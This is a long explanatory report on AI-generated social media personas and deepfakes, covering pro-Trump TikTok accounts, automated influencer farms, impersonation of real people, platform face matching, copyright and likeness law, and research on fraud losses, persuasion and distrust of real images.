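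Several of the accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Trump reposted a video from one of them, in which a platinum-blonde woman made unfounded claims about California's governor. She had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts, on 15 January, and an American one the next day. Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab found another dozen accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. An analyst at the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube. Neither the newspaper nor the researchers it consulted found similar networks on the left.

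TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that they belonged to spammers who wanted engagement, and said it was removing the accounts. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches people about AI, thought the operators were trying to spread political messages and create an "illusion of a consensus". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, a co-director of the Purdue group, suggested that some operators were adjusting their characters to suit particular audiences. One had changed a woman's appearance six times in 37 videos. The Republican National Committee said it was not involved.

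Some of this evidence fits either explanation. Spammers change a character's hair to see what attracts more viewers, and campaigns do the same to reach different voters. The absence of left-wing accounts doesn't settle much either, since a spammer who found that pro-Trump videos did well would keep making them. Hundreds of people copying the same successful video can also create a false impression of a majority without intending to.

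Other evidence would separate the two:

| Evidence | Expected from spammers | Expected from a political sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Platform payments, shop sales, subscriptions or sale of the account | Payment from a client |
| Subjects over time | Whatever is popular, sometimes including the other side | One side throughout |
| Place and timing | Wherever the views are | Close races and the weeks before a vote |
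| Other accounts on the same devices | Babies, fortune-telling, celebrities | Known political networks |

TikTok can check most of this, though outsiders can check very little. The newspaper's article gives the company's conclusion but none of the records behind it. TikTok also has a reason to prefer the spam explanation, because a covert campaign before an election would embarrass it more. Even its own records might not show whether a client had hired a contractor to run the accounts, since the client would pay outside the platform and the contractor's accounts could look just like a spammer's. Proving it would take a contract, a leak or a former employee. Outsiders could still have learned something from what the accounts posted after the midterm elections on 3 November, but only from those that TikTok had left online. An archive of the removed accounts, open to researchers, would have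 let them test TikTok's finding.

On the public evidence, money is the more likely motive for most of the accounts. The operators reporters have reached in similar cases, including the Indian student behind Emily Hart, wanted money. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* gives @jessicaa.foster as an example of the same wave, and that account led to a page selling adult pictures. The captions, with spellings such as "presidont", also don't look like the work of a well-funded campaign. None of this rules out a sponsor behind some of the 304 accounts. Zuhair Lakhani of the synthetic-influencer company Doublespeed told The New York Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had asked for its services. Lakhani said Doublespeed had refused but that many other companies accept such contracts.

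### How much of the work is automatic

Generators have automated the pictures almost everywhere, but the rest of the work varies a great deal from one operator to the next.

| Operation | Who makes the posts | Who deals with the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Aitana López | Staff plan the posts and finish the generated pictures by hand | Staff answer comments and write the paid chats |
| Goose promoters | Probably hired helpers with generated pictures | Probably the same helpers, with copied messages |
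| Rosabella's creators | Individuals adapt scripts and generate a speaker and a voice | Hardly anyone, since viewers click through to a shop |
| Doublespeed | Software, with some human finishing | Software posts comments |

Doublespeed offers the most automation of the four. Maiberg (2025) reported in *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* that its clients pay $1,500 to $7,500 a month, and that the most expensive plan covers 3,000 posts, or $2.50 each. AI makes the accounts and the posts, and a person does a final 5% of "touch up". The software then identifies which posts did well and makes many variations of them. The company runs the accounts on real phones so that TikTok's systems will treat them as ordinary users. Lakhani said that 15 accounts had brought one client 4.7 million views in less than four weeks, or about 313,000 per account.

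A hacker who broke into Doublespeed's systems in 2025 could control more than 1,000 phones, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*. Futurism's *Phone Phreaks* reported that a leaked list contained over 400 TikTok accounts, about half of which were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. The operation was therefore real but smaller than the "thousands" of accounts in the company's sales pitch. Central control makes such a network cheap to run, but it also lets one intruder take over all of it. In a later break-in, described in 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*, someone tried to make the accounts post insults about Doublespeed's investor.

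Smaller operators are automating too. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* describes TikTok accounts on which AI tools and automated pipelines are replacing human work. Some stay online for months despite posting material that TikTok prohibits. Most of this software only publishes posts. An article in Science, which Indicator summarised in early 2026, warns of AI agents that, unlike older bots that repeated fixed messages, could adapt to their surroundings and act together as "swarms". No operation in the table is known to work that way. Doublespeed comes closest, but a client still chooses the product and a person still checks the posts.

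Operators will probably automate conversation next. Language models can already write convincing replies, and a persona with hundreds of paying subscribers needs a lot of them. In the documented cases, people reportedly write the replies. Operators may prefer people because a wrong answer can lose a customer or expose a fraud, or some may already use models without reporters being able to tell.

### Characters that belong to the platforms

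Platforms have also run their own persona accounts. In September 2023 Meta introduced 28 AI characters that users could message, some with the faces of celebrities it had paid. Others, such as Liv, whose profile called her a Black queer mother of two, and Grandpa Brian, a retired businessman, had invented faces. Their Instagram profiles carried generated pictures and the words "AI managed by Meta". Meta stood to gain users' attention, since people who chat with a character stay longer in an app that earns money from advertising.

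Few people noticed Meta's AI profiles until December 2024, when Connor Hayes, a Meta executive, told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Users then found the old profiles and mocked them. Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah published a conversation with one of them, Liv, whose replies described an almost entirely white team of creators. A chatbot can make up such an answer, so it is poor evidence about the team. Meta deleted the profiles in January 2025, saying a fault had prevented users from blocking them. It also said people had managed these accounts as part of an early experiment.

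## What happens when the copied face or body is a real person's?

Meta paid the celebrities whose faces it gave to its chat characters, but most operators who copy a real person's likeness neither pay nor ask permission. Some pose as a known person, attributing to them things they never said and deceiving their followers. Others put a generated face on a real creator's footage. Viewers don't mistake the persona for the creator, but the creator loses credit, viewers and sometimes income. Operators can also use someone's photographs to generate new images of that person in scenes that never happened, often sexual ones.

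### The Mia Goth picture

The actress Mia Goth filed for divorce from the actor Shia LaBeouf on 6 October 2026. Two days later an Instagram account named "Mia Goth | Fan Page" (@miagoth_) posted a picture of her in a T-shirt with the words "My ex is my biggest fan", according to Geo News' *Mia Goth breaks silence on 'My Ex Is My Biggest Fan' selfie* (2026). The account had more than a million followers and a blue verification badge. The picture was an AI fake, and Goth had nothing to do with it.

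Many people took the post for Goth's own comment on the divorce. The A.V. Club's *Mia Goth would like to know why Instagram allows AI Mia Goth* reports that OK! and People were among the outlets that ran stories, and that The Verge said hundreds of thousands of people had interacted with the post. On 9 October Goth's representative told the celebrity news site Just Jared that the actress doesn't use Instagram or any other social platform (Stern, 2026, *Mia Goth's Rep Slams Instagram Over Viral AI-Generated Photo*).

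On 13 October, The Verge published a fuller statement from the representative, Christine Tripicchio. Goth's team had filed several complaints about the account, which "continues to post counterfeit, AI images of Mia Goth", according to the statement as quoted in *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI Images of Her* (Bryant, 2026). Tripicchio also called it "disconcerting on a fundamental level" that a fan account could qualify for the badge. The account disappeared the same day. Meta did not immediately answer The Verge's questions but later confirmed that it had removed the profile. AsiaOne's *Mia Goth criticises Meta after AI-manipulated image* (2026) attributes the removal to a violation of Meta's terms, and International Business Times UK's *Mia Goth's Viral 'My Ex Is My Biggest Fan' Photo Was AI* (2026) specifies impersonation.

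If impersonation was the reason, the fake picture alone might not have been enough. Meta does not ban AI-generated pictures of real people, and its labelling rules exempt still images, according to Geo News. The same picture could probably have stayed up, unlabelled, on an account that nobody would mistake for Goth's. This account was a borderline case because its name included "Fan Page", but its handle and badge suggested that it was hers. The A.V. Club blames Meta's decision to sell badges. Even a properly checked badge would show only who holds the account, not whether its pictures are real.

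### Real faces with new words and actions

Unlike Goth, who has no accounts, the influencers in *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) have their own, but someone else used their faces to talk about politics. Steel and colleagues at a Canadian research centre found at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that had posted 3,201 videos since 7 August 2026. The operators took footage of real influencers, some of them Canadian, added AI voices and altered the lips to match a script, which was often also written by AI. The scripts targeted Canadian viewers with divisive messages about the US-Canada trade war.

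The videos drew 22.1 million views, an average of about 6,900 each. The researchers concluded that the network's operators are almost certainly outside North America. An influencer who finds out about the copying can post a denial, but it will mostly reach people who already follow the real account.

Persona accounts also use celebrities' likenesses to promote their characters. @ayannasoblack, the account that posted the fake John Cena pictures, had started a few days earlier with a picture of its character in bed with a man who looked exactly like the porn actor Johnny Sins, Indicator reported. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* describes similar bed scenes, not disclosed as AI-generated, with the basketball player LeBron James, the streamer iShowSpeed and Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Like @ayannasoblack, these accounts aimed to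 sell nude images of their personas.

People who aren't famous can also be targets. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in October, in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*, that TikTok users have altered real arrest footage so that police officers appear to kiss and grope the women they are arresting. The women may never learn of the clips, and few have a publicist who could issue a denial. The officers are victims too, since the clips falsely show them committing sexual assault.

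### New faces on other people's videos

新京报's *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改，被用于产品推广和诈骗* (2026) summarises a November 2026 BBC report on accounts that copy a creator's video frame by frame and replace only the person, which people in the business call "reskinning". The British guitarist Sophie Lloyd found videos of her playing on several accounts, with a generated woman in her place. One Facebook account had posted hundreds of clips of a guitarist called Mila Vasari, and at least three matched the music, movements and facial expressions in Lloyd's videos. The BBC found no evidence that Vasari exists. In some clips her fingers were deformed, or she plucked strings that did not move.

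A copy can get more views than the original. Kjetil Krogstad, a Norwegian who dances in a suit with a teacup in hand, learned from fans in March that someone had copied one of his videos with an AI-generated rabbit as the dancer. The rabbit got millions of views, more than Krogstad had. The account behind it was also selling a course on making money from AI content, so the stolen dance advertised the method. The American comedian Julia Jasunas found AI accounts using her jokes. Stand-up comedians post clips to sell tickets, and a viewer who thinks the generated comedian wrote the joke won't buy one for Jasunas's show.

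Tina Kendall, who studies internet culture at Anglia Ruskin University, told the BBC that these operators look for videos that are already popular and use software to copy them cheaply. She added that young, white, feminine characters who meet conventional beauty standards tend to get the most attention.

Hill (2026) reported in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* that in June 2026 the two platforms took steps to remove AI-generated influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent. Critics had made a related complaint about Shudu, but her maker worked largely from a doll. The operators of these influencers seem to have taken the work of living women who compete for the same viewers and sponsors. In August, Michelle (2026) described in *AI Is Put On Blast For Stealing Creators' Faces, Businesses Could Suffer* similar worries about lost income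 and damaged reputations among creators whom scammers had impersonated.

People can also put a different face on a woman's videos and use them to sell subscriptions. Carolina Samani, a content creator in Miami, reported to Instagram several times that an account called Julia Rossi was doing this with her videos to sell pornography. The account stayed up for many months, and Instagram removed it only while Fortune (2024) was investigating. Samani's followers could recognise the room, the clothes and the movements, but a stranger who saw only the Rossi account had no reason to suspect that the videos showed another woman's body.

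### Personas made from someone's photographs

An operator can use DreamBooth, LoRA or reference photographs to make an image generator reproduce a real person's face from a handful of pictures, and most Instagram users have posted more than that.

*Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a lawsuit by MG, as the court papers call her, and other women against men who, they allege, used their feeds to create AI porn influencers. MG was a personal assistant in Scottsdale, Arizona, who waited tables at weekends. She posted pictures of herself at Pilates or by the pool with friends and had no wish to become popular. Celebrity impersonators need a face that people recognise, but people who make personas need an unfamiliar one, because subscribers who recognised the woman would know that the persona was fake. An attractive person with few followers is therefore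 a better source than a star, and is also less likely to find out.

In July 2026 Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, with a short-lived feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a generated picture. Meta did not notify the people depicted, and anyone who objected had to opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, while Meta pointed to the tool's built-in protections. OpenAI's cameos, by contrast, had required people to scan their own faces before anyone could use them.

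### How a platform matches faces

To find copies of a face, a platform needs something to compare uploads with. On YouTube, a person who wants protection submits a selfie-style scan. Face-recognition software typically finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and passes it to a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. The developers have trained the network on many pictures of many people, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists even if the lighting or the hairstyle differs. The software then makes a template from each face in an uploaded video and compares the two:

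similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u is the enrolled template and v is the one from the upload. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and |u| is the length of u when treated as an arrow. If templates had only two numbers and the enrolled face were (0.6, 0.8), a face with the template (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, and one with (1, 0) would score 0.6. If the platform's cut-off were 0.9, only the first would count as a match.

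The cut-off for a match has to be strict because platforms make so many comparisons. YouTube said in 2025 that users upload about 20 million videos a day. If each video contained one face, and the software wrongly matched two different people once in ten million comparisons, every enrolled person would get about two false alarms a day. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more copies, especially when the generated face differs slightly from the person's real one.

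YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to creators in its partner programme in October 2025 and later to all adults with an account. The tool shows people videos that match their likeness, and they can ask YouTube to remove them. YouTube doesn't remove matches automatically, since the tool also finds genuine clips of the person, and YouTube can leave a video up if, for example, the video is a parody.

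Meta announced a narrower system in October 2024, aimed at scam adverts that use celebrities' pictures. When its other software flags an advert as a possible scam of this kind, Meta compares the face in it with the public figure's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta confirms that the advert is a scam, it blocks the advert. Meta says it deletes the facial data straight after the comparison, whatever the result. The company had reason to be careful, because in 2021 it had shut down Facebook's older face-recognition system and promised to delete more than a billion people's face templates.

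### Whom face matching misses

Neither system was designed for everything that can happen to a likeness. This is how matching against the victim's own face would work in the cases above:

| Case | Face that viewers see | Would a match find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goth's T-shirt | Goth's | Yes, if Goth had enrolled and the platform checked ordinary pictures |
| Trade-war videos | A real influencer's | Probably, since only the lips are new |
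| Mila Vasari playing guitar | Invented | No |
| Krogstad's dance | A rabbit's | No |
| Persona made from someone's photographs | That person's, or close to it | Depends on how close |

Even a famous person like Goth can easily fall outside such a system. She has no profile on Instagram or Facebook, so Meta would have had no official profile picture to compare with the fake. The fake was also a post, and Meta built the system for adverts. A match would not have shown that the picture was fake anyway, because it only identifies the person in a picture, and fan pages are full of real pictures of their stars.

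YouTube's tool helps only people who have enrolled, and those with the least public profile have the least reason to enrol. To be protected by it, MG would have had to suspect in advance that someone might copy her face. Enrolment also means giving a large company a scan of one's face, which some of the people most worried about misuse will refuse to do. The face template YouTube holds doesn't help with copies posted on TikTok, Telegram or a subscription site.

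To find reskinned videos, a platform could compare the sound, the sequence of movements or the spoken words with earlier uploads, since the copyist leaves these largely unchanged. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in October 2026 that the company was trying to combat AI replication of content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*). According to 新京报, Instagram is developing ways to detect copies that keep the original lines or joke and replace only the pictures, and Meta notifies users when someone reposts their video without permission. Software that compares movements could wrongly flag an honest guitarist who plays the same song with the same fingering as someone else.

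Lookalikes can cause a face-matching system to miss a copied face or flag a real person. An operator who mixes two women's photographs may get a face that scores below the cut-off for both, though friends of either might notice the resemblance. A real person who looks like an enrolled celebrity may score above the cut-off and have to defend their own videos. The platform cannot resolve these cases from the picture alone and would have to find out whether the person in the video exists.

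### Reporting an account to the platform

Every victim can report a fake to the platform for free, but the well-documented cases are discouraging. Goth's team complained repeatedly, and the account disappeared on the day The Verge published its article. Samani waited months until a reporter took an interest. The actress Jamie Lee Curtis wrote that even her lawyers and social media teams couldn't get a fake video of her taken down, according to TheWrap's *Jamie Lee Curtis Warns of AI Threat Over Fake Video*.

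These cases probably make reporting a fake to the platform look less effective than it is, because journalists choose victims whose reports have failed. But the cases do show that fame and lawyers don't guarantee a quick removal.

Removal may not last, either. Alwyn Cruz, a creator who exposes AI music accounts, told the BBC that operators quickly open a new account when a platform closes the old one. Cruz has found copies of drummers and taekwondo athletes as well as guitarists. Meta says it is exploring ways to limit the reach of accounts that repeatedly break the rules, but this would help only if it could recognise when the same operator opens a new account.

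### Copyright

Copyright protects a photograph or recording, not the face in it, and usually belongs to the person who made it. People can therefore make a copyright claim if someone copies their selfie, but usually not if someone copies a picture that a friend or press photographer took of them, unless the photographer signs over the rights.

A copyright notice is the most practical remedy for a creator whose video someone has reskinned. In the United States, a platform that wants protection from liability has to remove material promptly after a valid notice. If the uploader objects, the platform must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court, so a creator who can't afford to sue may see the video go back up. In the UK and Denmark, a platform also risks liability if it knows of an infringing copy and leaves it up.

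The strength of a copyright claim depends partly on how much the new video copies. The intellectual property lawyer Kristin Grant told Fortune that an operator might defend a face swap as transformative, meaning that it adds enough to the original to count as fair use. That defence seems weak for a swap that changes only the face. Krogstad's case is harder, because the rabbit video may reproduce the dance but none of the recording. US copyright can cover choreography but not simple social dance steps, and it protects a comedian's exact words more than the idea of the joke. If someone has trained a generator on a woman's photographs, each new picture may not copy any particular photograph. American judges have disagreed on whether the training itself infringes copyright.

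### Rights in a likeness

A law against taking the likeness itself would fit Goth's or MG's case better. Of the three countries, the United States has the strongest tradition of such laws, known as the right of publicity, but they are state laws and vary widely. Many apply only to advertising or selling. Those laws clearly cover an operator who sells a persona's pictures, but they may not cover someone who posts a fake picture for likes.

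The victim also has to be identifiable, which is a problem when the face is gone. Grant thought that creators in Samani's position could still have a strong claim. In 1974 a US appeals court let the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher pursue a claim over a cigarette commercial in which his face was not visible, because viewers could recognise his car by its markings. Lloyd's fans might similarly recognise her playing. A woman with few followers, whose body and bedroom viewers wouldn't recognise, would struggle to prove that she was identifiable.

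Some states have updated their laws for AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and image, and also covers suppliers of tools made mainly for unauthorised copying. In April 2025, members of both parties in Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which would have given people a national right over realistic digital copies of their face and voice and required platforms to remove such copies after a notice. The bill would have done little about an invented face on a real person's body, because a copy had to be readily identifiable as the person.

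In 2025, the Danish government proposed adding such a right to the Copyright Act. Under the proposal, nobody could publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without consent until 50 years after that person's death. Parody and satire would remain lawful. The right would not depend on fame or advertising, so it would cover both MG's situation and Goth's. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026, but bills and their dates often change, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check the current text of the act. The right would also have little force against an operator in a country that doesn't recognise it.

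The UK has no general right to one's image. Celebrities use "passing off", an old rule against misleading customers about who made or endorsed a product. The singer Rihanna won a passing off case against Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her photograph, after the courts found that buyers would think she had approved it. A claimant must have a commercial reputation and show that the public was misled. An unknown woman has no such reputation, and a fake with a clear AI label may mislead nobody.

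### Intimate images

Legislators have moved fastest on sexual pictures. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty to find identical copies does little against someone who still has the model, because a generator can produce a slightly different picture each time.

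The act does not give victims their own right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, was meant to provide one. Until such a law takes effect, women like MG have to rely on other legal claims, and they first need to know whom to sue.

In England and Wales, sharing an intimate picture of someone without their consent, including a fake one, has been an offence since January 2024. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to make one, even if nobody publishes it. The law therefore applies to an operator at an earlier stage than US federal law does, but the police still have to identify the operator, who may live abroad. Danish criminal law also punishes people who share private pictures of someone without permission.

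These laws apply only if the picture is sexual enough and the victim is recognisable in it. The fake arrest videos may not meet the first condition in the United States, because the federal definition requires nudity or explicit sexual acts, and kissing or groping a clothed woman is neither. The English definition includes acts that a reasonable person would consider sexual, so the groping might count, though the kissing probably would not.

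The second condition is an obstacle for someone whose body appears under a generated face, because the US act requires that the person's face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, be visible in connection with the image. Samani might have qualified if a court had accepted a tattoo or a recognisable room as a distinguishing feature, but an operator can have the generator remove a tattoo along with the face.

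## What harm have these accounts been shown to do?

A woman whose face an operator has copied can show the copy as evidence. Harm to people who only see a fake account is harder to establish because it requires working out what would have happened without the account, since people fell for fraud, changed their minds and distrusted the news long before image generators existed.

### Money lost to fraud

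The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, reports AI-related losses separately. Total reported losses came to $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI marked 22,364 of about a million complaints as "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million, or 4.3%, of the losses.

| | All complaints | Average loss | AI-related complaints | Average loss |
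|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every kind of crime | 1,008,597 | $20,699 | 22,364 | $39,946 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $118,500 | 4,356 | $145,097 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $40,126 | 626 | $30,418 |

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, so it covers cloned voices and chatbot-written messages as well as generated faces, and presumably fake investments that merely promised "AI trading". It misses victims who never realised that AI was involved. The FBI says the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the $8.6 billion in all investment losses shows that there are many such victims, but the gap could also exist because most investment fraudsters don't use AI.

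The average AI-related complaint involved about twice the usual loss. Much of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more profitable. Investment fraud costs victims far more than most other kinds, and it makes up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. In romance fraud, where a generated face should matter most, the AI-related losses were smaller than average, though with only 626 such complaints, a few large losses could reverse that result.

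The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a larger database that includes reports from the FBI, so the two agencies' totals should not be added together. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, the FTC put reported losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion. Impostors took over $3.5 billion of this, and victims whose first contact came through social media lost over $2 billion. Neither category is limited to scams that use generated images. An impostor may, for example, just phone someone and claim to be from their bank. Most victims never report the fraud. After adjusting for this, the FTC estimated that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the losses reported that year.

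According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), fraud losses recorded by British banks rose 4% in 2025 to £1.28 billion. Losses to romance, investment and purchase scams, which often start online, were the highest on record. But losses to impersonation scams and "CEO fraud", in which a criminal poses as the victim's boss, fell to record lows. Copied faces and voices should have made those two crimes easier, so better defences at the banks seem to have outweighed any help that AI gave the criminals.

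Estimates of British romance fraud losses differ by source. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* gives the banks' figure as £39.2 million, while *Stay alert* (2026), a Wrotham Parish Council notice to residents, gives £102 million for the same year. The notice also reports that investigators are seeing more AI-generated images.

Australian scam losses have fallen from their peak. The *Targeting scams report* from Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, puts them at A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.0 billion in 2024 and A$2.18 billion in 2025. Losses reported to Scamwatch in the first three months of 2026 were 17% lower than a year earlier, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026). American losses kept rising, although fraudsters targeting either country can use the same AI generators. Generators alone therefore can't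 explain the national trends, though Australian losses might have fallen further without them.

The harm is clearer in individual cases. In January 2025 the French broadcaster TF1 reported that a woman called Anne had paid €830,000 to fraudsters posing as Brad Pitt. They had sent her fake pictures of the actor in a hospital bed. It is still uncertain how much the pictures added to months of affectionate messages, since romance fraudsters also succeed with stolen photographs.

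Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reached a similar judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They found that harms from AI-made content are well documented, but that data on how common and severe they are is very limited. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, which rely heavily on news coverage, and embarrassed victims often stay silent. One of the few population figures comes from a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made AI-generated intimate images of them without consent. For fraud, investigators could take a random sample of cases, check the fraudsters' profile pictures for signs that AI made them, and compare losses between cases with and without generated pictures. This would at least show how often generated people appear, though fraudsters who use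 them may differ in other ways from those who don't.

### Changing people's opinions

Researchers have tested AI-written messages much more thoroughly than generated speakers. In a typical experiment, people say how strongly they agree with a statement, read a message or chat with a model, and then answer again. Bengio and colleagues collected results from several large studies:

| Subject | Participants | Format | Shift from AI | Shift from human messages |
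|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | Text to read | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | Text to read | 9 points | 8 points |
| Policy issues | 76,977 | Conversation | 12 points | Not compared |
| Trivia answers | 1,242 | Conversation | 17 points | 9 points |

The studies measured the shifts in different ways, so the rows can't be compared with each other. Within each row, AI did about as well as people or better. The propaganda study's comparison is especially relevant because its human messages came from real covert campaigns. One study also found that models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.8 points more persuasive.

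These participants had agreed to take part and paid attention to the message, whereas someone scrolling past an AI-generated Trump supporter can ignore her and may see the opposite view a moment later. Getting a message in front of people also often costs more than writing it, so cheaper writing helps a propagandist less than one might conclude from the table.

Showing a speaker's face may make a message only slightly more persuasive. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 7,609 Americans and 72 political and public-health clips. Each person saw a clip, read a detailed transcript, or got neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video, but video had only a slightly greater effect on their attitudes than the transcript. The speakers were real, so the result applies to generated speakers only if viewers believe they are real people.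 A persona's videos mostly offer opinions rather than document events, so they would gain little over text.

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested a deepfake in a study of 5,750 Americans. Nearly half of the people who saw a fake video of a politician in an invented scandal believed the scandal was real. The share was about the same among people who heard a fake audio recording or read a written report of the same scandal.

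From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The experiment is the closest thing to a field test of fake personas, and it caused an ethical scandal. The accounts claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Members award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, and the researchers' draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators protested. Unlike most social media users, the forum's members had asked to be persuaded. The researchers also didn't assign human and AI replies at random, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the invented life stories from that of the arguments.

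A study of a real influence campaign found no meaningful link between exposure to its posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans and checked which posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. About 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The study covered only one platform and couldn't rule out small effects, and the agency's staff, not AI, wrote the posts.

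### A false sense of majority

Fake supporters may influence viewers by making an opinion look popular, even if none of them is persuasive. Suppose a viewer has no idea whether a claim is true and thinks any independent person is right 60% of the time. Each person who agrees with the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Five people who agree raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If one operator runs all five accounts, the viewer has heard only one opinion, and the probability should be 60%.

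In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* that "swarms" of coordinated AI agents could make a view appear to have many independent supporters. Each agent would keep a consistent identity and memory, and the agents would join different communities. The article describes how this could work, but it doesn't report any experiment or real-world measurement showing that a swarm changed anyone's opinion.

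Experiments with people support parts of the mechanism. Damon Centola, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups, each of which had to agree on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always insisted on another one. The group generally switched when confederates made up more than about a quarter of its members, and kept the old name when they made up less. However, participants had no attachment to the original name and earned money for matching one another, so political convictions should be much harder to shift.

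Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested a weaker signal on a real news site, randomly giving some of 101,281 new comments a single fake upvote. Those comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average than comments the researchers had left alone. Readers tended to correct fake downvotes, so ratings were easier to push up than down. Rating a comment is also a much smaller commitment than voting in an election or adopting a belief.

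The public evidence about the 304 pro-Trump accounts on TikTok consists of view and follower counts. To find out whether the accounts created an "illusion of a consensus", researchers would have to ask people who had seen them, and similar people who had not, how many Americans they thought supported Trump.

### Doubt about real pictures

Someone who learns that lifelike fakes exist may start to doubt genuine pictures, as members of r/RealOrAI did over time.

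Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw a short clip without any explanation, and others saw the full video, which reveals that it is fake. When asked whether Obama had really said it, about half correctly answered no, 16% answered yes and 33% were unsure. More people were unsure after the unexplained clips (35% to 37%) than after the full video (27.5%). Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, but this is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the news may have been more likely to say they were unsure.

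In a later field experiment, Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues measured people's behavior as well as their stated views. They worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from generated ones. These readers' trust in news fell slightly, by 0.1 standard deviations, and they also trusted the newspaper itself less. Yet they visited its website 2.5% more often in the following days, and slightly more of them were still subscribers after five months. They seem to have valued a reliable source more once they had doubts about what was real. But these were readers of a respected newspaper, and people who don't regularly read one may respond by ignoring news.

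Warnings about deepfakes can also do harm. In two survey experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that such warnings made people disbelieve real political videos without making them better at spotting fakes. The experiments tested warnings, so they don't show that seeing generated people in a feed has the same effect.

Public figures can exploit doubt about whether images are authentic by dismissing real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing this the **liar's dividend**. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated.

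In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. It worked when participants had read about the scandal but was largely ineffective when they had seen a video of it. It did not reduce general trust in the media.

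The exception for video may not last, because the experiments predate cheap, lifelike AI-generated video and participants had good reason to trust what they saw. Repeating them with today's viewers would show whether video evidence still holds up against a denial. The studies also measured support immediately after a single denial, whereas real scandals last for weeks and journalists can check the recording.

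### Human creators and their audiences

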